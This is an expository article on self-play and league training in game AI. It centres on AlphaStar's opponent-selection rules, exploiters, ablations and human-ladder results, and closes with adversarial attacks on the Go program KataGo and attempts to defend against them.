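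The results therefore show that skill can transfer from a pool of snapshots and simple scripts to a script the agent has never played. Tencent's TStarBot-X later made similar gains against unfamiliar bots. Lee and colleagues' results don't show how much the snapshots contributed, because their comparisons don't include an agent trained on the seed scripts alone. Such an agent might have done nearly as well, since the seeds follow a fixed plan and attack when they are strong enough, much as the built-in AI does.

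Self-play also did not make up for the lack of practice against the test opponent. Liu and colleagues trained an agent against the Elite bot with the same race and map. It did about as well as Lee and colleagues' agent at levels 4 and 5, but won 79% and 69% of games at levels 6 and 7, where Lee and colleagues' agent won 50% and 60% with the fog on. TStarBot1 won at least 90% at both levels, but used far more computing power. All these agents had different hand-written actions, so the difference in training opponents explains only some unknown part of the gaps.

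Card games allow cleaner comparisons because training takes little compute. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained the same network in three ways for a four-player game and tested it against three copies of a rule-based player, where an even share of wins is 25%. The network won 43.5% of games after training against its current self, 40.6% after training against its snapshots, and 37.8% after training against only the rule-based player. Both forms of self-play therefore worked better than training against the test opponent itself. Patwa suspects that the rule-based player kept steering games into the same few situations. The small advantage of the current self over snapshots conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' result, but it is within the noise of 1,000 test games, and each method had only one training run. With a second learning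 algorithm, training against the current self again worked best, but training against snapshots worked slightly worse than training against only the rule-based player.

Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, measured how often an agent plays its original opponents as the training pool grows. The game was Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands. In one run, the pool started with 26 fixed opponents and gained a snapshot of the agent every 10,000 games. The fixed opponents' share of the games fell from 91% in the first tenth of training to 31% in the last, although the matchmaking favoured evenly matched opponents instead of choosing uniformly at random.

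Another training recipe drew at least 40% of its opponents from a fixed set of 30. Two language models that had played no part in training won 7.3% of their games against the resulting agents, compared with 14.8% against agents trained without this minimum. The extra practice with fixed opponents didn't help against other trained agents. In a tournament of 20, the agents trained with the minimum finished 17.7th on average, while those trained without it finished 14th.

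## How AlphaStar's league works

By the time AlphaStar's reinforcement learning began, it could learn little more from playing the built-in AI, so better opponents had to come from its own training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained one network per race to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of Blizzard's ladder. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR, which raised the supervised agent's win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss.

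DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. AlphaStar's league also stores past snapshots of its agents, but it differs from fictitious self-play in two ways. Agents play more often against opponents they still struggle to beat, and some agents train only to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind compares these agents to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without needing to beat everyone themselves.

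### Choosing opponents by win rate

The rule for drawing past opponents is called prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP. The learning agent has a set of candidates, all of them snapshots, and an estimate of its own win rate x against each one. It plays candidate B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all candidates C, and f is a function that turns a win rate into a weight. Vinyals and colleagues use two such functions:

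- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the agent most often.
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x) gives the most weight to opponents of about the agent's own strength.

Suppose the agent beats four candidate opponents in 95%, 70%, 50% and 20% of games. The table shows how often it would play each one.

| Agent's win rate | Even draw | (1 − x)^p, p = 1 | (1 − x)^p, p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
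|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 3% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 0.70 | 25% | 18% | 9% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 30% | 25% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 48% | 65% | 24% |

With p = 2, for example, the weights are 0.0025, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9825, gives the percentages.

The exponent p controls how strongly the draw favors harder opponents. Near p = 0, all four opponents are drawn almost equally often, while at p = 10 the hardest would be drawn for 99% of the games. The AlphaStar paper does not specify p. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale version of the system, rebuilt from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, whose main agents use p = 2. The open-source function in *ding.league.algorithm* also uses p = 2.

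The first weighting is the default, and it avoids wasted games by giving zero weight to an opponent that the agent always beats. However, it gives the highest weight to an opponent that the agent never beats, and the agent learns as little from certain losses as from certain wins. The second weighting equals the variance of the result when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so it is highest when the outcome is most uncertain and zero when a win or a loss is certain. Vinyals and colleagues use it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

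Code for this formula also has to handle the case where all the weights are zero. If an agent has lost every game, x(1 − x) is zero for every candidate, and the formula divides zero by zero. The function in *ding.league.algorithm* then picks each candidate with equal probability. It has no such rule for an agent that has won every game, although the (1 − x)² weights are then all zero too.

### Why the default weighting aims at the worst case

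In a league of 500 snapshots, an agent might beat 499 of them in 95% of games but win only 20% against the last one, which has found a rush that the agent usually can't stop. If every snapshot is equally likely to be chosen as the opponent, the agent meets this rush in about one game out of 500. Learning to beat it 95% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by only 0.15 percentage points. The agent would gain far more by improving one percentage point against each of the others, so training for the average does little to fix the weakness, even though a human opponent who discovered the rush could use it in every game.

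With (1 − x)², the agent plays about a third of its games against the same snapshot. That share falls to 7% once the agent wins 70% of those games, and to 0.2% once it wins 95%. The agent then plays more of its games against the snapshots it now beats least often.

The connection to a worst-case goal can be made more exact. Ignoring draws, training against opponents drawn with weights f(x_B) changes the network roughly in the direction

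Σ_B f(x_B) ∇x_B,

where ∇x_B is the direction in weight space that raises the win rate against B fastest. If f(x) = (1 − x)^p, this is also the direction that most quickly reduces

Σ_B (1 − x_B)^(p+1).

With p = 0, this is the sum of the agent's loss rates, so training maximises the average win rate, as in fictitious self-play. With p = 2, it is the sum of their cubes. In the example, the unstoppable rush accounts for only 3% of the sum of loss rates, but 89% of the sum of cubes. As p grows, the largest loss rate comes to dominate the sum, and the agent is trained to do as well as possible against its most difficult opponent. Vinyals and colleagues therefore describe f_hard as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation. They consider this especially important in StarCraft because the game is so non-transitive that an agent with a high average win rate may still be easy to exploit.

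The weighting also counters forgetting. If the agent's win rate against an old snapshot falls from 95% to 50%, the snapshot's weight rises a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.25. This works only if the estimated win rate is up to date. An agent seldom plays the snapshots it beats easily, so if the estimates came only from its training games, they could take a long time to reflect that it has forgotten how to beat one of them. AlphaStar's training system therefore includes evaluators, separate programs that run extra games to keep the estimates current.

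### The main agents

The league trains twelve agents at once. Each race has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The three roles differ in which opponents the agents play, when their snapshots join the league, and how likely they are to be reset to the supervised agent.

| Role | Opponents | When a snapshot joins the league | Return to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
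| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all past players, 15% PFSP against forgotten main players and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | current main agents, or their snapshots if the current ones are too strong | after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | always, after each snapshot |
| League exploiter | PFSP against all past players | after beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each snapshot |

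The main agents are the ones DeepMind used in the end. For them, "self-play" means playing the latest version of any of the three main agents, so the Protoss agent also practises against the current Terran and Zerg agents, which are different networks. These games preserve the fast learning of naive self-play, while the 50% of games played against all past players guard against cycling. The remaining 15% target specific weaknesses.

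DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source library for reinforcement learning, shows one way to program these rules. The threshold for a strong player is adjustable there. With the 70% from DeepMind's paper, a main agent finds its next opponent as follows:

1. With a probability of 50%, it considers every snapshot in the league and draws one using (1 − x)².
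2. With a probability of 15%, it checks the snapshots of the main exploiters. If it wins less than 30% of its games against any of them, it draws one of these snapshots using (1 − x)². Otherwise it picks one of the three main agents at random and checks that agent's snapshots. If it wins less than 70% against any of those, it draws one using (1 − x)².
3. With a probability of 35%, or if the checks in step 2 find no one, it picks one of the three main agents at random and plays the current version. If it wins 30% or less against that version, it plays one of that agent's snapshots instead, drawn using x(1 − x).

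When a main agent has no weaknesses of the kind that step 2 looks for, it therefore spends half its games on self-play.

The check for forgotten players can flag snapshots that the main agent hasn't forgotten how to beat. Its newest snapshots are almost as good as the agent itself, so it may win less than 70% of its games against them. DI-engine includes code to fix this, but the developers have commented it out. The code works backward from the newest snapshot, discarding snapshots as long as each older one is at least as easy to beat as the one after it.

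For example, suppose the agent's win rates against five snapshots, from oldest to newest, are 95%, 60%, 90%, 75% and 55%. The remedy discards the last two, because newer snapshots are normally harder to beat. It stops at the third because the second is harder to beat despite being older, which suggests that the agent has forgotten how to beat it. The second snapshot then gets 93% of the games. Without the remedy, it gets only 37%, and the newest gets 46%.

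### The exploiters

A main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents. It starts as the supervised agent, which has almost no chance against main agents that have trained for weeks. Vinyals and colleagues therefore have it play half of its games against past snapshots of the main agents while its chance of winning is below 20%. Snapshots are drawn with weight x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of beating the snapshot, so it mostly meets opponents of about its own strength. At first these are mostly early snapshots. As the exploiter improves, it plays later ones more often, until it can compete with the current main agents.

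The exact rule differs between versions. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 10% instead of 20% and use no coin toss, so their exploiter always plays a snapshot when it falls below the limit. DI-engine also has no coin toss, and its limit is adjustable.

When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, a frozen copy joins the league. Each main agent wins less than 30% of games against the copy, so the copy qualifies for both the special check in step 2 and the general draw. With (1 − x)², an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time has a selection weight of 0.49, almost 200 times that of an opponent it beats 95% of the time. The main agents practise against the copy until they learn to counter the new exploit, and the copy's selection weight falls. Meanwhile, the exploiter restarts from the supervised agent's weights and trains to find another weakness.

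Resetting an exploiter to the supervised agent adds variety. An exploiter that kept its weights might go on refining a strategy that the main agents have already learned to stop. After a reset, it has access to the whole range of human strategies and needs to find only one that works. It may end up relying on a single plan and losing to anyone who expects it, but that doesn't matter because it only serves as practice for the main agents.

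League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They draw their opponents from all past players, including snapshots of other exploiters. At each snapshot, they have a one-in-four chance of being reset to the supervised agent, so they train through four snapshots on average before starting over. This gives them longer to develop a strategy but makes them less varied than main exploiters. No main exploiter trains against them, so they can specialise without defending against an opponent that targets their weaknesses.

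The implementations also weight the league exploiters' opponents differently. Vinyals and colleagues mention only PFSP, whose default weighting is f_hard, and DI-engine uses (1 − x)². Liu and colleagues use a variant called "linear capped", which, judging by its name, limits the weight of the hardest opponents.

The rules for adding snapshots to the league also vary. In DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.player*, an agent of any role must first train for a minimum number of steps, such as a billion. Its snapshot then joins the league once it beats all the relevant opponents often enough or has trained for twice the minimum. In DeepMind's description, main agents simply add a snapshot every 2 billion steps.

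Exploiters can also add strategies to the league that no main agent has played, which stored snapshots of the main agents can't do. If the main agents have no air defence, for example, an exploiter could beat them by building an air force. But the exploiter has to find that strategy by reinforcement learning, and it may fail. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave exploiters explicit goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses.

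The fixed roles were new in October 2019. In the league DeepMind described that January, new competitors branched off from existing ones, and each had its own learning objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat a group of them and build more of a certain unit. The system adjusted these objectives during training. That league ran for 14 days and included only Protoss-against-Protoss games.

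The final January version of AlphaStar was a set of networks drawn from the league's Nash equilibrium, so an opponent could face a different network in each game. The final October version uses a single network per race, the main agent. Because it can't switch between specialists, it is more important that the main agent has practised against all of their strategies.

### How human games keep the opponents varied

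Exploiters start from the supervised agent because reinforcement learning alone would probably never find many of the strategies that humans play. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages their use. To discover that air units can be useful, it would have to build and control them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

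DeepMind describes how this training narrows an agent's play even when it begins with several strategies. The agent improves faster with the easier strategies, so it uses them more and practises the others less, which makes the others look even worse. It could abandon a good strategy simply because that strategy takes longer to learn. Its snapshots would then stop using the strategy too, so later agents would get no practice against it.

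AlphaStar uses human games in two ways to prevent this after the supervised stage.

The first is a penalty for moving away from the supervised agent's action probabilities, like the one Opanowicz later used. It applies to every agent in the league. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. In the form usually used to make one network imitate another, it is

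Σ_a π_sup(a | s) log(π_sup(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)),

where π_sup is the supervised policy. Suppose that the supervised agent would start an air unit 10% of the time in some situation. If the learning agent's probability falls to 5%, the divergence is 0.02, using natural logarithms. If it falls to 0.1%, the divergence is 0.37, about 18 times as much, and it keeps growing without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent can therefore come to prefer other strategies, but giving one up completely is costly.

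AlphaStar's network receives a summary of a human player's strategy, called z, as an additional input. One part of z is the build order, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The other part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. During the supervised stage, the network learns to play according to z. The researchers set z to zero in 10% of cases so that the network also learns to play without a given strategy.

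In reinforcement learning, the main agents receive a z drawn at random from human games and extra rewards for following it. The reward for the build order depends on the edit distance, which is the fewest items that must be inserted, removed or replaced to turn the agent's build order into the human's. If z begins with a Pylon, two Gateways and an Assimilator, and the agent leaves out one Gateway, the distance is 1. The reward for the other part of z depends on how many entries differ. Each type of extra reward is active only 25% of the time, so the agent often has more freedom to depart from the human's plan.

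As a result, one network can play many openings, rushing in one game and building up its economy in the next. This makes the league more varied than you would expect from its number of snapshots. When DeepMind tested the finished agents against humans, it gave the agents no z and let them choose their own strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a large number of human games and that choosing what to include in z took knowledge of StarCraft. Liu and colleagues object that AlphaStar relies so heavily on human data that it is more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. The penalty does discourage play that no human in the recordings has tried, so the league might miss a good strategy. But an agent meant to play humans benefits most from practising against the strategies that humans use.

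### From a finished game to a better agent

The main reward is the result of the game between two players matched in the league. Vinyals and colleagues don't discount it, so a win after twenty minutes earns the same reward as a win after five. This removes the incentive to attack early that a low discount factor gave Opanowicz's agent.

In a game against a snapshot, only the learning agent can use the experience. DI-engine's *League Overview* explains that a game between two identical copies that are both still learning provides twice as much training data.

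During training, the value estimate uses the opponent's observations as well as the agent's, which makes it easier to distinguish a lucky win from a well-played one. The policy never receives the opponent's observations, and finished agents don't need the value estimate to play.

AlphaStar combines several methods for updating the policy, one of which DeepMind developed for it. This method, the upgoing policy update, is designed to learn from good stretches of play even if the agent goes on to lose. It uses the return

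G_t = r_t + G_{t+1} if the next action turned out at least as well as the value estimate predicted,

G_t = r_t + v(s_{t+1}) otherwise.

The upgoing return is calculated backwards from the end of the game. It keeps the actual result as long as the agent's later actions were average or better. When it reaches a worse action, it replaces everything from there on with the value estimate. Suppose the agent defends well against an attack at minute five, then makes a mistake at minute nine that loses the game. The ordinary return would count the defence as part of a loss, while the upgoing return credits it with the promising position the agent had reached before the mistake.

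The games also have to run separately from the learning. The programs that play them fetch new weights every 10 seconds, while the learner continuously updates the network and uses each piece of data twice. Some of the data therefore comes from a slightly older policy. The update corrects for this by comparing how likely each action is under the old and new policies, and it limits how much any single action can count.

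### Scale

Each of the twelve agents plays 16,000 games at once, or 192,000 across the league. TStarBot1, which trained against the built-in AI, ran 1,920 at once. Each agent's games need the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each, or about 50,000 cores for the whole league. Each agent also uses 32 of Google's tensor processing units to run and update its network. Training lasted 44 days and created almost 900 players.

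A league of that size has about 400,000 possible pairings. But the coordinator, the program that assigns all the games, needs only the twelve learning agents' win rates against every other player to choose opponents, and there are fewer than 11,000 of these.

Most exploiters probably joined the league because their time had run out, without having beaten all their targets. The learner processes about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps take roughly 11 hours and a main agent should add about two snapshots a day, which fits one main agent's snapshot number 40 appearing on day 20. If every exploiter had always trained up to its time limit, the league would have gained about 1,000 players in 44 days, and more if any exploiter had reached 70% early. The actual number was a little lower.

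Few research groups could repeat training on this scale. When Tencent's researchers tried to follow AlphaStar's configuration for *TStarBot-X* (2020), they could generate data at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

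## What AlphaStar's experiments show about past opponents and exploiters

Rerunning the full league without one of its parts would have taken weeks each time. Vinyals and colleagues instead tested the parts in a smaller version, where all agents played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and training stopped after 10 billion steps. At the learner's usual speed of 50,000 steps per second, that takes a little over two days, compared with 44 for the full league. By default, only main agents took part, and they played half their games against current versions and half against past versions drawn by PFSP.

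Each Elo rating rests on 11,000 games against a fixed group of test opponents. The group included the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters that the full league had produced for Protoss, along with 17 agents that follow particular strategies. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0. The rating formula uses e where the chess formula uses 10, so a 400-point lead means a 73% win rate instead of 91%. An approximation in the paper gives 84% for the same lead, so rating differences translate into win rates only roughly.

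### Past opponents, current opponents or both

The first comparison changed only how the main agents' opponents were chosen.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn evenly (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, drawn by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (naive self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

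The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training. Vinyals and colleagues use it as a rough measure of forgetting.

Naive self-play scored only 21 Elo points below the mixture. That gap corresponds to the mixture winning 51 or 52% of games, and a second training run might well reverse it. But on average, the naive self-play agent lost more than half its games against at least one of its past versions, while the mixture won 71% of games against even its most difficult past version. At this scale, training against past versions therefore mainly reduced forgetting and added very little strength against the test group.

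Training on stored opponents alone was slow. PFSP finished 246 points behind naive self-play, and FSP 376 points behind, probably because a snapshot is always older than the agent that plays it, so an improving agent wins most of these games and learns little from them. PFSP's 130-point lead over FSP comes from selecting the hardest snapshots, but even those are out of date. Vinyals and colleagues also found that PFSP did better than FSP on every other measure they tried, including how exploitable the resulting population was.

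The experiment may understate the effect of stored opponents in a longer run. If main agents saved a snapshot every 2 billion steps, as in the full league, each had only about five by the end, compared with almost 90 after the league's 44 days. The agents therefore had few old strategies and little time to forget them. Elo is an average, so it can also hide a serious weakness that few test opponents exploit.

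AlphaStar's use of human games probably also limited how far the agents could drift into a cycle during naive self-play. Most other projects don't have this help.

### What the exploiters added

The second comparison kept the half-and-half mixture and added exploiters to the league in two stages.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
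| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is one group of agents' expected win rate against another when the two groups' mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group could do better by changing how often each of its members plays. If P is the table of the first group's win rates against the second, and p and q are the two mixtures, the first group's performance is pᵀPq.

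Suppose one group contains Rock and Paper, and the other contains Rock, Paper and Scissors. If everyone in one group plays everyone in the other, each side gets half the points. But if the second group plays Paper two thirds of the time and Scissors one third, the first group wins at most 33%, counting draws as half, whatever it plays. Relative population performance therefore reflects the first group's lack of Scissors, which the average win rate does not.

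Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this measure because a single agent's performance means little in a cyclic game. They also showed that a wider range of strategies improves a group's performance. A league therefore scores higher for including exploiters even if its main agents are no better. The rise from 6% to 62% shows that the league as a whole became harder to exploit, but AlphaStar's final version for each race is a single main agent. The Elo gain of 284 points is more relevant to that agent. With that gain, it would win roughly two thirds to three quarters of its games against a main agent from the league without exploiters.

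The experiment favours the exploiters in two ways. The test group contained 20 league exploiters, so main agents that had trained with exploiters had already faced that kind of opponent. The exploiters also need their own computing power. In the full league, nine of the twelve learning agents are exploiters, each with the same hardware as a main agent. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* estimated that renting the league's processors for 44 days at Google's public prices would cost $3.24 million, of which about $2.4 million would pay for the exploiters. The experiment doesn't show how much the main agents would have gained from using that computing power for extra training. Researchers at Tencent later questioned how reliably exploiters of this kind find weaknesses.

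### Human games made a larger difference

Vinyals and colleagues also rated scripted bots and agents with less human data on the same scale.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in AI, Very Easy (level 1) | 418 |
| Built-in AI, Elite (level 7) | 603 |
| Supervised agent | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
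| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent that trained against current and past versions of itself ended up rated far below the weakest built-in AI. With full use of human games, the same training reached a rating of 1,540, which was 1,391 points higher. The choice between current and past opponents changed the rating by at most 397 points, and adding exploiters raised it by 284.

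Reinforcement learning that started from the supervised agent added only 84 Elo points to what imitation had achieved. A penalty for departing from the supervised agent's play added another 380, and rewards for following human strategies added 140 more. Evidently, one network can provide much of the variety a league needs if it has human games to learn from.

A test of the limit on actions per minute suggests that this variety is easily lost. Cutting the limit to a tenth of its normal value lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,145, but doubling it also lowered the rating, to 1,411, and removing it gave 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that faster agents spent more of their training refining micro than learning diverse strategies.

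### Why some tests used fixed opponents

Self-play is a poor setting for comparing two learning algorithms because the win rate stays near 50% and each algorithm produces its own opponents. If the algorithms lead to different strategies, an outside rating reflects both the quality of the algorithm and the luck of which strategies the agents met.

Vinyals and colleagues avoided this by training agents against a fixed, even mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters from the full league. They measured how well each algorithm found a best response to this mixture by its average win rate. A basic version of AlphaStar's algorithm won 49% of its games. A better way of updating the value estimate raised this to 73%, and the upgoing policy update raised it to 82%. When the value estimate did not use the opponent's observations, the win rate was 22%.

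The Elite bot would have been too weak for this comparison, since the fine-tuned supervised agent already beat it almost every time. It was still useful for comparing network designs before reinforcement learning. Supervised agents with the simplest design won no games against it, while those with the complete design won 87%. The researchers used both scripted and learned opponents as fixed tests, depending on how strong the agents already were.

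### Evidence from the full league

During the 44 days of the full league, the main agents of all three races grew steadily stronger, while the main exploiters became less successful. Since the exploiters restart from the same supervised agent, this decline suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses they could find in the available time.

In AlphaStar's league, newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters, but exploiters often beat one another in cycles. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone, counting only cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games.

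Part of this gap exists because many more groups include an exploiter than consist only of main agents. If each of the three main agents saved two snapshots a day, they contributed about 260 of the league's almost 900 players. Those 260 can form about 3 million groups of three, while another 118 million groups include at least one exploiter. By this estimate, about one in 40 groups with an exploiter forms a cycle, compared with one in 15,000 groups of main agents, so the rate is still several hundred times higher with an exploiter.

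The contrast doesn't measure how non-transitive StarCraft II is, because the league's rules let exploiters, but not main agents, specialise in one plan. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) later analysed an 888-by-888 table of the league's results and found broad support for the spinning-top shape. Because it used games from the same league, it can't settle Czarnecki and colleagues' doubt about how the league's formation affects that shape.

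At each point in training, the researchers also calculated the Nash equilibrium among all players created so far, and most of the weight was on recent players. Main agent number 40, for example, gained weight when it joined the league on day 20 and lost it five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely. If the league had been cycling, old players would have regained weight as their strategies started working again.

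The earlier league of January 2019 had the same tendency. DeepMind reports that its early agents favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons (defensive buildings, here placed near the enemy) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). Later agents gave up these openings and built more workers than usual, or sacrificed two Oracles (flying units) to disrupt the opponent's economy.

All these comparisons use players from inside the league. For an independent test, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 held-out opponents in a separate league without exploiters. Each had to follow one hand-chosen strategy, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. A main agent counted as beating a strategy if it won more than 80 of 160 games. The share of strategies the main agents beat rose steadily during training, so their gains weren't limited to opponents they had practised against.

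The 17 opponents were still easier to prepare for than a determined human would be. They followed strategies from human games, which the main agents had also learned from, and they did not train to beat the finished main agents. A main agent could also win just over half its games against each of them and still have many weaknesses.

### Matches against professional players

An earlier version of AlphaStar won two matches against professionals before DeepMind announced it. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on December 12, 2018, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later, after more training. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss. MaNa specialises in Protoss and was among the ten strongest players of that race, according to DeepMind.

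These games took place on one map, and AlphaStar could see details of every visible unit without moving a camera. It also used a different network in each game, so neither player could learn a network's habits in one game and exploit them in the next.

On January 24, 2019, MaNa won a live game against a new prototype that had to move a camera like a human player. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days. MaNa scouted the prototype's large army of Stalkers and defeated it with Immortals, heavily armoured ground units. In *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II*, Jeffrey described this as finding a weakness.

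A single game can't show whether the camera, the short training or the choice of strategy caused the loss. But the camera version lost even though DeepMind's internal estimate put it above 7,000 MMR, well above both professionals. The loss illustrates that a league's own ratings are poor evidence about weaknesses that no agent in the league exploits.

### Anonymous games on the human ladder

The final AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, with a camera view and a limit of 22 actions per five seconds. The table compares the supervised agents with the final ones.

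| Race | Supervised agent, MMR | Final agent, MMR | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

The final agents rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster with all three races. League training added an average of about 2,350 points to the supervised agents' ratings. These results are the strongest evidence that self-play in a league can prepare an agent for human opponents, although they don't separate the contributions of current opponents, past opponents and exploiters.

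The individual ratings are uncertain because they rest on few games. Winning 18 of 30 games is compatible with a true win rate between about 42% and 75%, which spans roughly 500 MMR against opponents of equal rating. Results against particular races varied even more. The Zerg agent's estimated rating was 5,531 against Terran, based on ten games, and 6,500 against Zerg, based on six.

AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know when they were facing it. In an earlier test, halfway through training, players identified an agent after 50 games, and the researchers stopped the test while the agent's rating was still rising. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts. Testing this way gave a fair estimate of ordinary playing strength, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit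 AlphaStar in repeated games.

MaNa said in DeepMind's October announcement, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". The Register wrote that AlphaStar wasn't very robust against unfamiliar tactics, but cited no test. TStarBot1 shows why such a test matters, because people beat it consistently once they recognised that it favoured one rush.

### Attacks on Go programs

The clearest evidence that a strong self-play agent can remain exploitable comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by playing itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of positions it examines in a search is called its number of visits.

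Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo with an adversary that works much like a main exploiter. They trained it to beat frozen copies of KataGo's network, starting with early snapshots and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could query the network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to its weights.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After they blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The second adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human, and 72% at 10 million visits. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

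The same adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. This cycle runs from amateur to superhuman play, so it fits poorly with the spinning-top picture and violates the assumption behind the guarantee for large pools.

People can also copy the attack. A Go expert on the research team used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have used the attack against several different Go programs.

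### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and KataGo learned to stop the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One new adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. Another won 56% against the stronger May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

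A second defence came closer to a league. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final version hadn't forgotten its defences against the earlier adversaries and beat them all, but the training protected it much less against new ones. The ninth adversary, which had used 26% as much computing power as the defended program, won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which started from an early checkpoint and used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096.

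Most of these adversaries learned variations of the ring attack that a human would recognise. One instead tricked KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. Changing the type of neural network didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

They conclude that self-play itself is a likely cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way gives an agent little reason to explore. They suggest training with populations of agents as a possible remedy but didn't test it. The nine rounds were also narrower than AlphaStar's league, because each adversary continued from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters restart from a network that can play many human strategies.

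But AlphaStar's exploiters had less time to train than the Go adversaries. A main exploiter trains for at most 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours, before it restarts. That is 2% of a main agent's total training, while the successful ring attack on the original KataGo used 14%. The comparison is loose, because the exploiter starts with human skills and the Go adversary started from nothing. Still, the exploiters' declining success in AlphaStar's league doesn't rule out a weakness that takes several days to find.

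### Tests of league training in other games

*FightLadder* (2024) tested leagues more directly, using the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents trained with a league or with policy-space response oracles had higher Elo ratings than agents trained through fictitious self-play or by pitting two learners against each other. However, both human players and newly trained agents could exploit all of these agents.

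*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how exploitable agents are in the same game, including one trained in single-player mode against the built-in AI. The researchers froze each agent and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving, using three random seeds. The single-player agent was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained in two-player mode. League training made the agents more robust, but the exploiters eventually won more than half of their games against every agent, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium.

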